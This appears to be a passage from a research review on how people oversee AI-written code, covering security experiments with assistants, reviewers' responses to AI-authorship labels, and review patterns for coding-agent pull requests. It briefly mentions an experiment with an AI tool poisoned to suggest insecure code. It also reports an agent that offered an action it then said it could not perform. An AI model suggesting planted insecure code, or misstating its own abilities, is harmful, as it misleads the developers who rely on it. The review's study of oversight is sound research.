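The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. Perry's participants had two hours for short tasks that mostly required a security decision, such as choosing an encryption method, while Sandoval's had two weeks for a program where the security risks came from ordinary memory handling. Perry and colleagues measured the share of answers that were fully secure, a much stricter standard than bugs per line. The programming language may matter too, since Perry's one C task also showed no clear harm.

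Looking back, Sandoval (2026) adds in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that people write so many bugs in C, with or without help, that these can hide a difference between the groups. Both groups wrote many of them, so the finding that the assisted group did no worse does not mean its code was safe. Sandoval also thinks that a web task, where the main dangers are flaws such as SQL injection, could give the opposite result.

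### Experiments with newer assistants

A study of a web task with a newer model found no such reversal. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, recruited freelance developers and analysed 159 of them in three equal groups, which used no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. Everyone wrote part of a Python website where users could register, log in and manage a list of links. The researchers told participants to pay attention to security and gave their code a point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided.

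| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working solutions | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Mean security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Mean self-rated security | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |

The differences in security score were not statistically significant (p = 0.077 for the three groups together), but they favoured the AI. SQL injection was less common with Gemini, whereas Perry and colleagues found it was more common with Codex. Gemini made almost no difference to some other weaknesses. For example, about 95% of solutions, with or without Gemini, failed to check that a request came from the logged-in user and not from a malicious page open in the same browser.

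Participants' ratings of their code's security, apparently on a seven-point scale, rose slightly along with the actual scores, but Jost and colleagues report no significance test for these ratings. All three groups were overconfident, since they rated themselves well above the middle of the scale for code that avoided about two of five weaknesses. The researchers could not watch the participants work and relied on them to report which tools they had used. They excluded 30 people who had not followed their group's instructions, including seven in the no-AI group who had used AI.

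Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers on two Java tasks that involved security interfaces, which are ready-made components that a program uses for things like encryption. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and the other without it. All of them knew the researchers would assess security.

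Copilot helped people get the harder task working. Twenty of the 22 developers who used it for the Gmail task succeeded, compared with ten of the 22 who worked without it. It did little for security, and none of the implementations in either condition was fully secure. In the connection task, for instance, no developer made the program check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have intercepted the traffic.

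Copilot also had no significant effect on how people judged their own work. Developers recognised that their code was insecure in eight of 44 cases without Copilot and three of 44 with it. Overconfidence caused by the assistant would produce a difference in this direction, but the numbers are small. The number who agreed that they had solved the task securely works out at 31 of 44 in both conditions. With Copilot, answers shifted from "disagree" to "neutral" more than to "agree".

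Only seven of these developers mentioned security in a prompt, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. One developer asked Copilot to review finished code for security and got several sound recommendations, but left the code unchanged. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practice. It then corrected 13 of 14 connections that used an outdated or unspecified version of the encryption protocol, and added about four in ten of the missing name checks. It offered no fix for most of the weaknesses in the Gmail task.

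Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, saw the same silence about security in a smaller and more open-ended study. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them program with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose among three realistic tasks, none of which mentioned security. According to the main account, not one of the 14 mentioned it in a first prompt, although they had just spent part of an hour discussing it. (One passage gives the figure as 12 of 14.)

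Only two of the 14 participants caught a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One was reading a function for updating a user's profile and saw that it took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. After fixing a bug, the other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained and learned of an attack they had not considered. The two did not stand out for their experience, and the engineer who caught the profile flaw was among the less experienced.

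Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants shift security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. A programmer who writes a profile function by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from and may think of the security risk then, while one who asks an AI for the function has to notice the risk afterwards. This account is plausible, but the study had no group working without AI, and engineers who write the same function by hand often forget security too.

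### Has anyone replicated the combination of less security and more confidence?

No direct replication of Perry and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared, and none of the later comparisons found both effects. The results so far are:

| | Security with the assistant | Confidence with the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perry and colleagues (Codex) | Lower on four tasks of five; pooled p = 0.056 | Higher on every task; no test reported |
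| Sandoval and colleagues (Codex) | Severe bugs per line at most 10% higher, for code that compiles | Not compared |
| Jost and colleagues (Gemini) | Slightly higher, not significant | Slightly higher; no test reported |
| Mousavi and colleagues (Copilot) | No significant difference; nothing fully secure | No significant difference |

Another experiment with Copilot also gives some evidence against the idea that AI assistants generally make code less secure. According to Jost and colleagues' summary, Asare and colleagues (2024) had 25 students and professionals write two programs in C, and found that solutions to the harder problem were more secure when participants had access to Copilot, while access made no difference on the easier one.

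The later experiments do not refute Perry's result either. None of them repeated its tasks, and a model that makes fewer mistakes could remove the harm without changing how people behave. Jost and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. In the Copilot experiment, every solution was insecure in both conditions, so a count of fully secure solutions could not have shown any harm from the assistant. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, call the findings in this field fragmented and note that they vary with study design. Other papers still present the combination of less secure code and greater confidence as an established fact about AI assistants. It would be safer to say that one small experiment found it with a model from 2022.

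Overconfidence itself is a more consistent finding. In the experiments with Gemini and Copilot, most people thought well of code that had serious weaknesses, with or without AI. The assistant may therefore cause trouble without making people more confident. If they are already too confident about code they wrote themselves, they may be just as confident about code they have barely read.

### Writing code with an assistant and reviewing code

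The participants in these experiments had to produce the code, not just judge it, so its security depended on the assistant's error rate as well as on their own checking. A small calculation shows how hard it is to separate the two. Suppose that people take their code from the assistant and add no flaws of their own. Let q be the share of suggestions that contain a certain flaw, and m the share of those flaws that people fail to notice or fix. The share of finished programs with the flaw is then

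q × m.

Perry and colleagues reported SQL injection in 36% of the assisted answers. That figure could come from a model that makes this mistake 40% of the time and users who miss it 90% of the time, or from a model that makes it 90% of the time and users who miss it 40% of the time. Only the rate at which users miss the mistake reflects their vigilance, and it can't be calculated from the finished programs alone.

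Likewise, if q fell from 90% to 20% while m rose from 40% to 100%, the share of flawed programs would drop from 36% to 20%, even though people had stopped checking. People using Gemini might have got good results despite checking less well, or they might have checked as well as before.

The group without an assistant does not help to estimate m, because nobody in it had anyone else's code to check. Sandoval and colleagues made a more useful comparison, with the model working alone. They had Codex write complete versions of the shopping-list program by itself, keeping the first compiling version of each function. They audited five of these programs and found 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function, compared with 2.21 in the programs that students wrote with the assistant. On these figures, having a person in charge did not reduce the rate of severe bugs. The students may have filtered out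 few of the assistant's mistakes, but they also wrote most of the code and added bugs of their own, and five programs is a small sample.

People may also learn less when they use an assistant. In Perry's directory task, the people who wrote secure answers either already knew that a path must be fully resolved before it is compared, or learned it from a web search. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched less. If so, they missed the flaw because they had never come across this fact, and reading the code more carefully might not have helped. Similarly, the medical students consulted drug references less when their software gave alerts.

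There is little direct evidence on lost learning over longer periods. *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, a survey by Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025), found that experienced developers felt their proficiency in secure coding declined when they used AI tools. Only about a quarter of the developers expressed confidence in AI-generated code, so the decline, if real, does not seem to come from general faith in the tools. Such surveys record people's views of their own skills, which may be inaccurate.

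Programmers and reviewers also have different goals. Someone programming with an assistant wants a working program, and each flaw they find delays finishing it, whereas a reviewer's job is to find flaws. One participant in Perry's experiment wrote, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now", which is reasonable halfway through a task but a poor reason to approve a colleague's change. One engineer whom Bappy and colleagues observed was satisfied with the assistant's output in the session but said the same result would not satisfy him at work. So people may check less in these experiments than they would as reviewers. But a reviewer who did not write the request may know less about what the code is for.

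Experiments that fix the assistant's mistakes in advance come closer to review, because q is then the same for everyone. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* describes a password-storage task for 76 freelance developers. Most had an imitation of ChatGPT that always suggested MD5, an old and insecure way of protecting passwords. Of those who saw warnings or guidance about insecure AI suggestions, 32% still accepted a weak implementation, often confident that it was secure. Jost and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues, in which professional developers were more likely to write insecure code when their AI tool had been poisoned to suggest it. Neither result shows whether people would have been more careful with the same suggestions from a colleague.

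All of these participants wrote ordinary code, so any conclusion about formal specifications is an inference. Perry's directory task suggests how the same mistake could occur in a specification. "The function opens a file only if its path starts with /safedir" sounds sensible, and someone who accepted the insecure function would probably accept that specification too. The insecure function would then pass verification.

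## Does being told that an AI wrote the code change how carefully people review it?

In the experiments so far, telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code has mostly made no measurable difference or made them somewhat more suspicious. None of the experiments clearly shows that the label makes people less careful, but few counted the errors reviewers caught, and all were short.

### The same code under two labels

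To isolate the effect of the label, experimenters show people the same code and randomly choose who to name as its author. Some use false labels and tell participants the truth afterwards.

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) used 60 small pull requests from open-source projects. They made two versions of the set. Each version attributed 20 changes to women, 20 to men and 20 to automated repair tools, and no change had the same kind of author in both. Each participant saw only one version, so the researchers could compare reactions to each change under two labels without anyone reviewing it twice.

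Experiments differ in what they tell reviewers about who wrote the code. In the experiments from 2020, "machine" meant a tool that repairs programs by itself. Some later experiments named a human author who had used AI. Reviewers may reasonably treat these cases differently, because a human author can answer questions about the work and take responsibility for it.

### Experiments from before modern language models

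In Huang and colleagues' experiment, 37 computer science students reviewed code changes while lying in a brain scanner fitted with an eye tracker. Before each change, they saw a photograph of the supposed author, or a picture of a computer, for five seconds. They then had 25 seconds to read the change, which altered about three lines on average, and press a button to accept or reject it. They thought the study was about how programmers think during code review.

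| Supposed author | Changes accepted | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

The acceptance rates differ significantly across the three labels (p < 0.05), and Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept changes from machines. But most of the difference is between the label for women and the other two. The acceptance rate for changes labeled as coming from machines was only 1.7 percentage points lower than for those labeled as coming from men. With roughly 570 judgments per label, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The acceptance rates also don't show whether reviewers rejected the right changes. Reviewers spent as long on changes attributed to machines as on those attributed to men, but the 25-second limit left little room for review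 times to differ.

Afterwards, participants acknowledged a bias against machines but not a gender bias. In their decisions, though, the gap between women and men was larger than the gap between men and machines. People seem to be poor judges of how a label affects them, which is a reason for some caution about surveys on this subject.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) gave ten students a more realistic task. Each student reviewed six bug fixes for a Java program that draws charts, with up to ten minutes per fix and access to the whole code base. The researchers attributed three fixes, chosen at random, to a repair tool called jGenProg and the other three to an invented programmer.

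The students judged 65% of the machine-labelled fixes correctly and 60% of the human-labelled ones. They accepted 60% of the machine-labelled fixes and 52% of the human-labelled ones, and spent just under six minutes on a fix in both cases. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only about 30 verdicts per label, the study could easily have missed even a 20-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

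The students did spend more time on the code that the fix changed under the human label, and more time on the tests under the machine label. The extra time on the tests could be a sign of care, since repair tools often produce fixes that pass the available tests without curing the underlying fault, which is a good reason to check what the tests cover. But a reviewer who wants to approve the fix because the tests look fine would also spend more time on them, and the gaze data fit both explanations.

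The statistical evidence for this shift is also uncertain. Bertram and colleagues report F(1, 5) = 2.149 with p < 0.05 for the interaction between label and gaze, but that F value with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.2, so one of the reported numbers is probably a misprint. A separate test of the time spent on the changed code was significant.

The same students rated fixes labelled as machine-generated less readable but better overall, and were more comfortable giving a critical task to the tool than to a person. Bertram and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Ryan and colleagues in which inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones. So students, at least, do not always distrust machines.

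### Accepting wrong revisions

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, came closest to measuring automation bias directly. On platforms such as GitHub, people can respond to a reviewer's comment with a suggested revision of the code, which others can accept with one click. Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a change that included such a suggestion. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the suggestion to a person or to an AI. The researchers knew whether each suggestion was correct, so they could separate over-compliance (accepting a wrong one) from under-compliance (rejecting a right one).

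Singh and colleagues found that the label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions. Participants accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex (p < 0.05), but there was no statistically supported evidence that this effect depended on the label.

This is the most informative null result about the label, because the sample was large and the experiment measured whether reviewers stopped an error or let it through. But it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If each participant judged one suggestion and half the suggestions were wrong, only about 96 people judged a wrong suggestion under each label, and the experiment would probably have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

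The complexity result supports Lyell and Coiera's idea that people defer more when an output is hard to verify. This evidence is more direct than theirs because Singh and colleagues varied complexity within one experiment. The reason for the effect is less clear. Wrong suggestions may be harder to tell from right ones in complex code, which would lower d′. Participants may also have become more willing to accept any suggestion, which would raise c.

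Code reviewers may defer to suggestions in general, whether they come from an AI or a person, as the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment seemed to. If so, they could over-rely on AI suggestions without trusting AI more than they trust people. An experiment that varied the authorship label would then find no effect, even though reviewers were accepting wrong suggestions from both sources.

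### More checking and longer looks

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 28 students to validate and repair code written by a language model, with or without telling them its origin. Disclosure increased some forms of checking and improved some aspects of performance, according to a summary by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that participants could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. This makes the comparison more convincing, because many participants would not have guessed the code's origin without being told.

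However, repairing code is a different job from approving it. Someone repairing a program knows that something is probably wrong and cannot finish without finding it, whereas a reviewer can finish at any time by clicking "approve".

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking to study how people review code. The 32 participants worked for 20 organisations and had seven years of experience on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. For each participant, the researchers highlighted parts of two files and labelled them as the output of a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

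Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. But they apparently read it no more closely, because the distance their eyes jumped between points did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat this distance as a measure of thoroughness, since short jumps suggest close reading and long jumps suggest skimming.

It is unclear whether the extra time helped reviewers find faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not score who found them. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more bugs. However, the meaning of eye movements is open to dispute. Bertram and colleagues treated long fixations and short jumps as signs of low trust and inefficient searching.

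The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. In one file, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin, while the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit. A participant who compared the two could find a discrepancy that was harder to see without the label. Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompts in their reviews, either as a requirement to check against or as background. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from having more to compare rather than from suspicion of AI.

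In interviews afterwards, 20 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed their criteria, for example by giving more weight to logical correctness.

### Ratings of the code and its author

Employers may worry that reviewers will think less of people who admit to using AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested this with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether a short note disclosed that the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior engineer or a much more senior principal engineer. The engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security and the author's competence and laziness, and could leave comments.

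Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on any of these ratings or on the number of comments. For competence, the difference was d = −0.07. (This d is the difference between two averages in units of the ratings' typical spread, and has nothing to do with the sensitivity measure d′.)

Reviewers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it, and they rated that engineer as more skilful. The experiment could therefore detect the effect of a label. The effect of the author's seniority did not differ significantly between junior and senior reviewers.

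Yabesi and colleagues had earlier found that an author's seniority did not affect students' judgments of code quality but did affect how long they spent reviewing. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals are more sensitive to rank because they work in a hierarchy every day.

Higher ratings for senior authors don't necessarily mean that reviewers missed more of their bugs. Three of the four pieces of code contained seeded bugs, but Butler and colleagues report how many comments people left, not how many of the bugs those comments identified. Seniority had no significant effect on the number of comments, though that number is a poor measure of vigilance because a reviewer can comment three times on variable names and still miss the bug. Some participants left no comments on code with seeded bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment.

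An earlier study by Gai and colleagues, which Butler and colleagues summarise, did find a penalty for using AI. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent (d = −0.31). Nearly all of this came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves:

| Reviewers | Effect of disclosed AI use on rated competence |
| --- | --- |
| Non-adopters at the Chinese company | d = −0.46 |
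| Adopters at the Chinese company | d = −0.02 |
| Microsoft engineers, 98% of whom used AI to write code | d = −0.07 |

The two studies are consistent if the penalty depends on whether reviewers use AI themselves. Only 41% of the reviewers in Gai and colleagues' study had adopted AI. But the comparison does not show that using AI removes the prejudice, because people who already thought well of AI were probably more likely to adopt it, and the companies also differ in other ways.

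### Choosing between two patches

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, studied what people do when they learn about a patch's author after making a decision. Of the 125 participants, the researchers analysed the answers of 93 (79 master's students and 14 professionals). For each of four real security vulnerabilities, participants compared two patches and chose the better one. One vulnerability was a flaw in handling file paths, much like the one in Perry and colleagues' directory task. Language models had written all the patches, and the researchers had checked that each one fixed its vulnerability without breaking anything else.

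The researchers then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them choose again. Each participant made four such decisions.

| Supposed author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 10 of 158 decisions (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| A language model | 30 of 158 decisions (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

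Across both groups, the odds of switching were about three times as high when participants learned that a language model had supposedly written their choice (p = 0.004). Some said they preferred human work, but most gave no sign that the author mattered, and more than 70% of the written explanations did not comment on it. The professionals showed no bias, but there were so few of them that a bias like the students' could have gone undetected.

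The procedure could have understated or exaggerated the effect. Participants had already chosen and explained a patch, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. They were also asked to choose again immediately after being told who wrote each patch, which may have suggested that authorship should matter.

Since every patch worked, nobody could catch or miss an error by switching. The experiment shows that some people prefer a human author when choosing between two acceptable patches, but not whether they would look harder for faults in a patch from an AI.

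### Which experiments measured errors?

Automation bias concerns errors that people let through. The experiments look less alike when grouped by what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Study | Participants | Effect of the AI or machine label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting wrong revisions | Singh and colleagues | 385 | None supported |
| Correct verdicts | Bertram and colleagues | 10 | None significant |
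| Success at validating and repairing code | Tang and colleagues | 28 | Some improvement |
| Acceptance rate | Huang and colleagues | 37 | Slightly lower, but close to the rate for men |
| Gaze | Khojah and colleagues | 32 | Up to 60% longer on labelled code; same thoroughness |
| Gaze | Bertram and colleagues | 10 | More time on tests, less on code |
| Ratings of code and author | Butler and colleagues | 447 | None detected |
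| Ratings of author | Gai and colleagues | Engineers at one company | Lower competence, mainly from non-adopters |
| Preference between patches | Iannone and colleagues | 93 analysed | More switching away from the AI |

Only the experiments in the first three rows measured how well people judged or repaired code. One of those had ten participants and another tested repair, so most of the evidence against a harmful label effect comes from Singh and colleagues. None of these experiments used formal specifications.

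If the label "AI" caused automation bias, reviewers should approve more faulty work under it, spend less time on it or rate it more highly. Bertram's students gave machine-labelled fixes higher marks for overall quality and accepted slightly more of them. Otherwise, where differences were statistically significant, reviewers checked AI-labelled work more, rated it lower or preferred human work.

Reviewers also say they are suspicious of AI-authored code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 65% reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones and about 61% said they required more evidence. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one.

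*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar survey about changes that had already passed automated checks. Respondents rated how willing they were to accept each kind of change without asking for more explanation. The largest difference was for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human-written one and 21 rated it higher. These differences probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned explanation from a human.

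More suspicious reviewers are not necessarily more vigilant, since a stricter standard for approval does not make them better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. They may also ask the author for a longer explanation, receive a convincing one, and still overlook the same missing condition. The surveys record what people say they require, which may differ from what they do when they are busy.

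### Could the experiments have missed a loss of vigilance?

Complacency tends to develop when people are busy and an aid has a good record, so the experiments were unlikely to produce it. In most of them, reviewing was the participants' only task, and they had no chance to learn that a particular tool was usually right. Khojah and colleagues invented an AI tool so that participants' experience with existing ones would not influence them. That is a sensible way to isolate the label's effect, but it also removes much of what might make reviewers careless.

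Almost all of the Microsoft engineers in the study already used AI to write code, and 81% used it for code review. If general familiarity with AI were enough to make people complacent, these engineers should have been likely to show it. But Butler and colleagues measured impressions, so their results might not have shown a drop in the number of bugs found.

Some reviewers may not have noticed the label. Butler and colleagues put the disclosure in the short message describing the change, without highlighting it, and did not ask participants afterwards whether they had seen it. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on AI-labelled code, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest, so at least some had read it. The others may have missed it or had nothing to say about it. People often look at information about an author without reporting it. In an eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues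 cite, every participant looked at the authors' profile pictures, but only 2% said they had.

This uncertainty affects the comparison with Gai and colleagues, who found a penalty of 0.31 at the Chinese company. Converted to the same scale, the confidence interval from Microsoft extends to a penalty of about 0.27, which rules out an average penalty as large as Gai's. But reviewers who miss the label dilute its average effect. If roughly one in seven overlooked it, the penalty among those who noticed could still be 0.31.

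Other experiments made the label hard to miss. Huang and colleagues showed the author alone on the screen for five seconds, and Khojah and colleagues highlighted the labelled code. Neither found that reviewers spent less time on the labelled code, so unnoticed labels cannot explain all of the results. Labels in working projects may also be less clear than those in experiments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that one pull request may contain human-written code, AI-written code, AI-written tests and later human repairs. A reviewer could not tell from an "AI-assisted" label which parts to check more closely.

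Being in an experiment may make people more careful. Someone in a brain scanner or in front of an eye tracker knows that researchers are watching, and may read everything thoroughly regardless of the label. This would hide a loss of vigilance that occurs when nobody is watching. Observation is only a partial explanation, because Skitka's students and the physicians in the medical trials also knew they were in a study and still followed wrong advice. However, it could make a small effect of the label harder to find.

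The most serious limitation of these experiments is probably their length. Each participant took part for about an hour at most, while a reviewer at work may see changes from the same AI tool every day for months. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed developers about their own use of AI, which gives some idea of everyday habits. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99% had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it "looks right" also reported more subtle bugs (a correlation of 0.66).

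These answers do not show that AI caused the careless reading. The developers were describing code they had requested for themselves, and running such code is a smaller commitment than approving a colleague's change. There are also no comparable figures for human-written code, which people may read no more carefully. Developers with more years of programming experience reported reading somewhat more carefully, but this does not show how people's reading changes as they get used to AI.

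In the results from Gai and colleagues, reviewers who had adopted AI showed almost no penalty against it. Familiarity may remove an unfair prejudice, so people judge AI-written code much as they judge any other code. Or indifference may be a stage on the way to over-trust, and reviewers who see hundreds of sound changes from the same tool will eventually stop looking closely. A single session cannot distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to vary the label at random for the same reviewers over several months, plant occasional errors, and count how many the reviewers caught under each label.

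## What happens to AI-written changes in working software projects?

In public software projects, people leave no comments on most changes, whether AI or a human wrote them. When they do comment on AI-written code, they ask fewer questions and give more instructions than they do on human-written code. Reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard, yet one study found that they approved more of it as they gained experience. None of these records show how many faults reviewers missed, so a shortage of time could explain the patterns just as well as automation bias.

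### How often do people review AI-written changes?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests from coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks. It used records of who commented on each request on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Of 33,596 such requests in fairly popular projects, 61% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

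Those figures include no comparison with human-written changes. For a fairer comparison, Duma and colleagues studied projects with pull requests from both agents and people. The last two rows below show comments per pull request, calculated from their counts.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| At least one human comment | 30% | 31% |
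| Comments from people only | 6% | 17% |
| Direct review comments from people, per request | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| People's instructions to AI agents, per request | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Most AI-written changes in these projects got a review, slightly more often than human-written ones, and people commented on almost the same share of both. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, and these also count as human participation. People wrote about 40% fewer direct review comments per AI-written change than per human-written one. This may not mean they checked less carefully, because the comparison did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

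The definition of a review makes a large difference to the results. Duma and colleagues counted comments, so they missed anyone who read a change closely and approved it without writing anything. About 69% of the human-written requests in their comparison had no human comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 14% of the human-written merged requests in another set of projects had no human review.

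Researchers also have to decide whether the developer who gave the agent its task counts as a reviewer. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of AI-written requests, while 21.5% of human-written requests were examined only by their author. AI-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, since the developer did not write the code but did ask for it and probably wants the task finished.

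### Longer conversations about AI-written code

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations, each about particular lines of code, from 300 projects. Conversations that people opened about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments. Those that people opened about AI-written code were 11.8% longer, or about one extra comment for every five conversations.

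This is compatible with the finding that many AI-written changes get no review. Duma and colleagues counted whether anyone reviewed a change, while Zhong and colleagues measured how long a conversation lasted once someone had started it. Suppose people start one conversation on each of 15 out of 100 AI-written changes and 30 out of 100 human-written changes. At the average lengths above, the AI-written changes would attract about 30 comments in total and the human-written ones about 53, even though the individual conversations about AI-written code would be longer.

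The extra comments may come from the agent, because the count includes its replies. These replies can add to the reviewer's work without adding scrutiny of the code. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then explained that it could not create one. The reviewer ended by asking it to say so before offering.

Requests to understand the code or the reasons for it also made up a smaller share of people's opening comments on AI-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). Suggestions that neither asked a question nor named a weakness made up a larger share (33%, compared with 12%). Like the instructions in Duma and colleagues' data, this suggests that people use the review partly to direct the agent. Asking why a change is needed can uncover a misunderstanding that an instruction would leave in place.

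In Zhong and colleagues' data, roughly half of the conversations that ended before any agent replied led to a related code change, whether the code was written by a human or an AI. The reported figures of 47.6% for human-written code and 17.5% for AI-written code are shares of all conversations, but they count only changes from those that ended before an agent replied. About two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued past that point, so the 17.5% leaves out any changes they led to.

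In this dataset, agents opened 928 conversations about AI-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was commenting on its own work. Few involved an agent reviewing another agent's work, which could in principle make up for missing human review.

### What reviewers say they require

In Rahman and colleagues' survey, most practitioners reported less trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human-authored ones, and many said they would block an AI-authored request if doubts remained. When they could not fully verify a change in time, 19.8% said they would approve a human-authored request with a note about the doubt, compared with 5.5% for an AI-authored one.

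Respondents' most common reason for approving human-authored changes was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-authored changes, only 23.8% chose tests, while 55.2% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. Some worried that an agent's tests might repeat the mistakes in its code. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review of AI-authored changes for 29.3% of respondents, twice the figure for human-authored changes.

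Duma and colleagues found fewer review comments on AI-written code, although one might expect more if people worked every day as the survey responses suggest. Different populations may explain part of the mismatch, though Rahman and colleagues recruited some respondents from the same dataset of projects. People can also reason through a change without leaving a comment. The survey also suggests that wanting more assurance doesn't always mean doing more checks. Respondents chose an average of 2.90 ways of verifying difficult logic in AI-authored changes and 3.03 in human-authored ones, though for AI-authored changes they ranked running the code and inspecting its tests higher, and reading the description of the change's purpose lower.

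### How developers oversee their own agents

Developers often check an agent's work before anyone else sees it, and interviews show some of the shortcuts they take. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. These developers limited what agents could do, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched agents at work. To save effort in review, some:

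- checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it;
- accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd;
- trusted the agent where they did not know the subject.

How carefully developers reviewed AI-written code varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

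Dhanorkar and colleagues identify trust in AI-written code in unfamiliar areas as a sign of automation bias. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer took the time to read the code but lacked the knowledge to judge it. The other three shortcuts look more like ways of coping with a large amount of code. The developers also complained that they had to review everything again each time an agent fixed a problem, in case it had changed something else.

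Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not always review its other actions as carefully. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. These actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so a later reviewer may be unable to catch the problem. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often, perhaps because people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and have more requests to approve.

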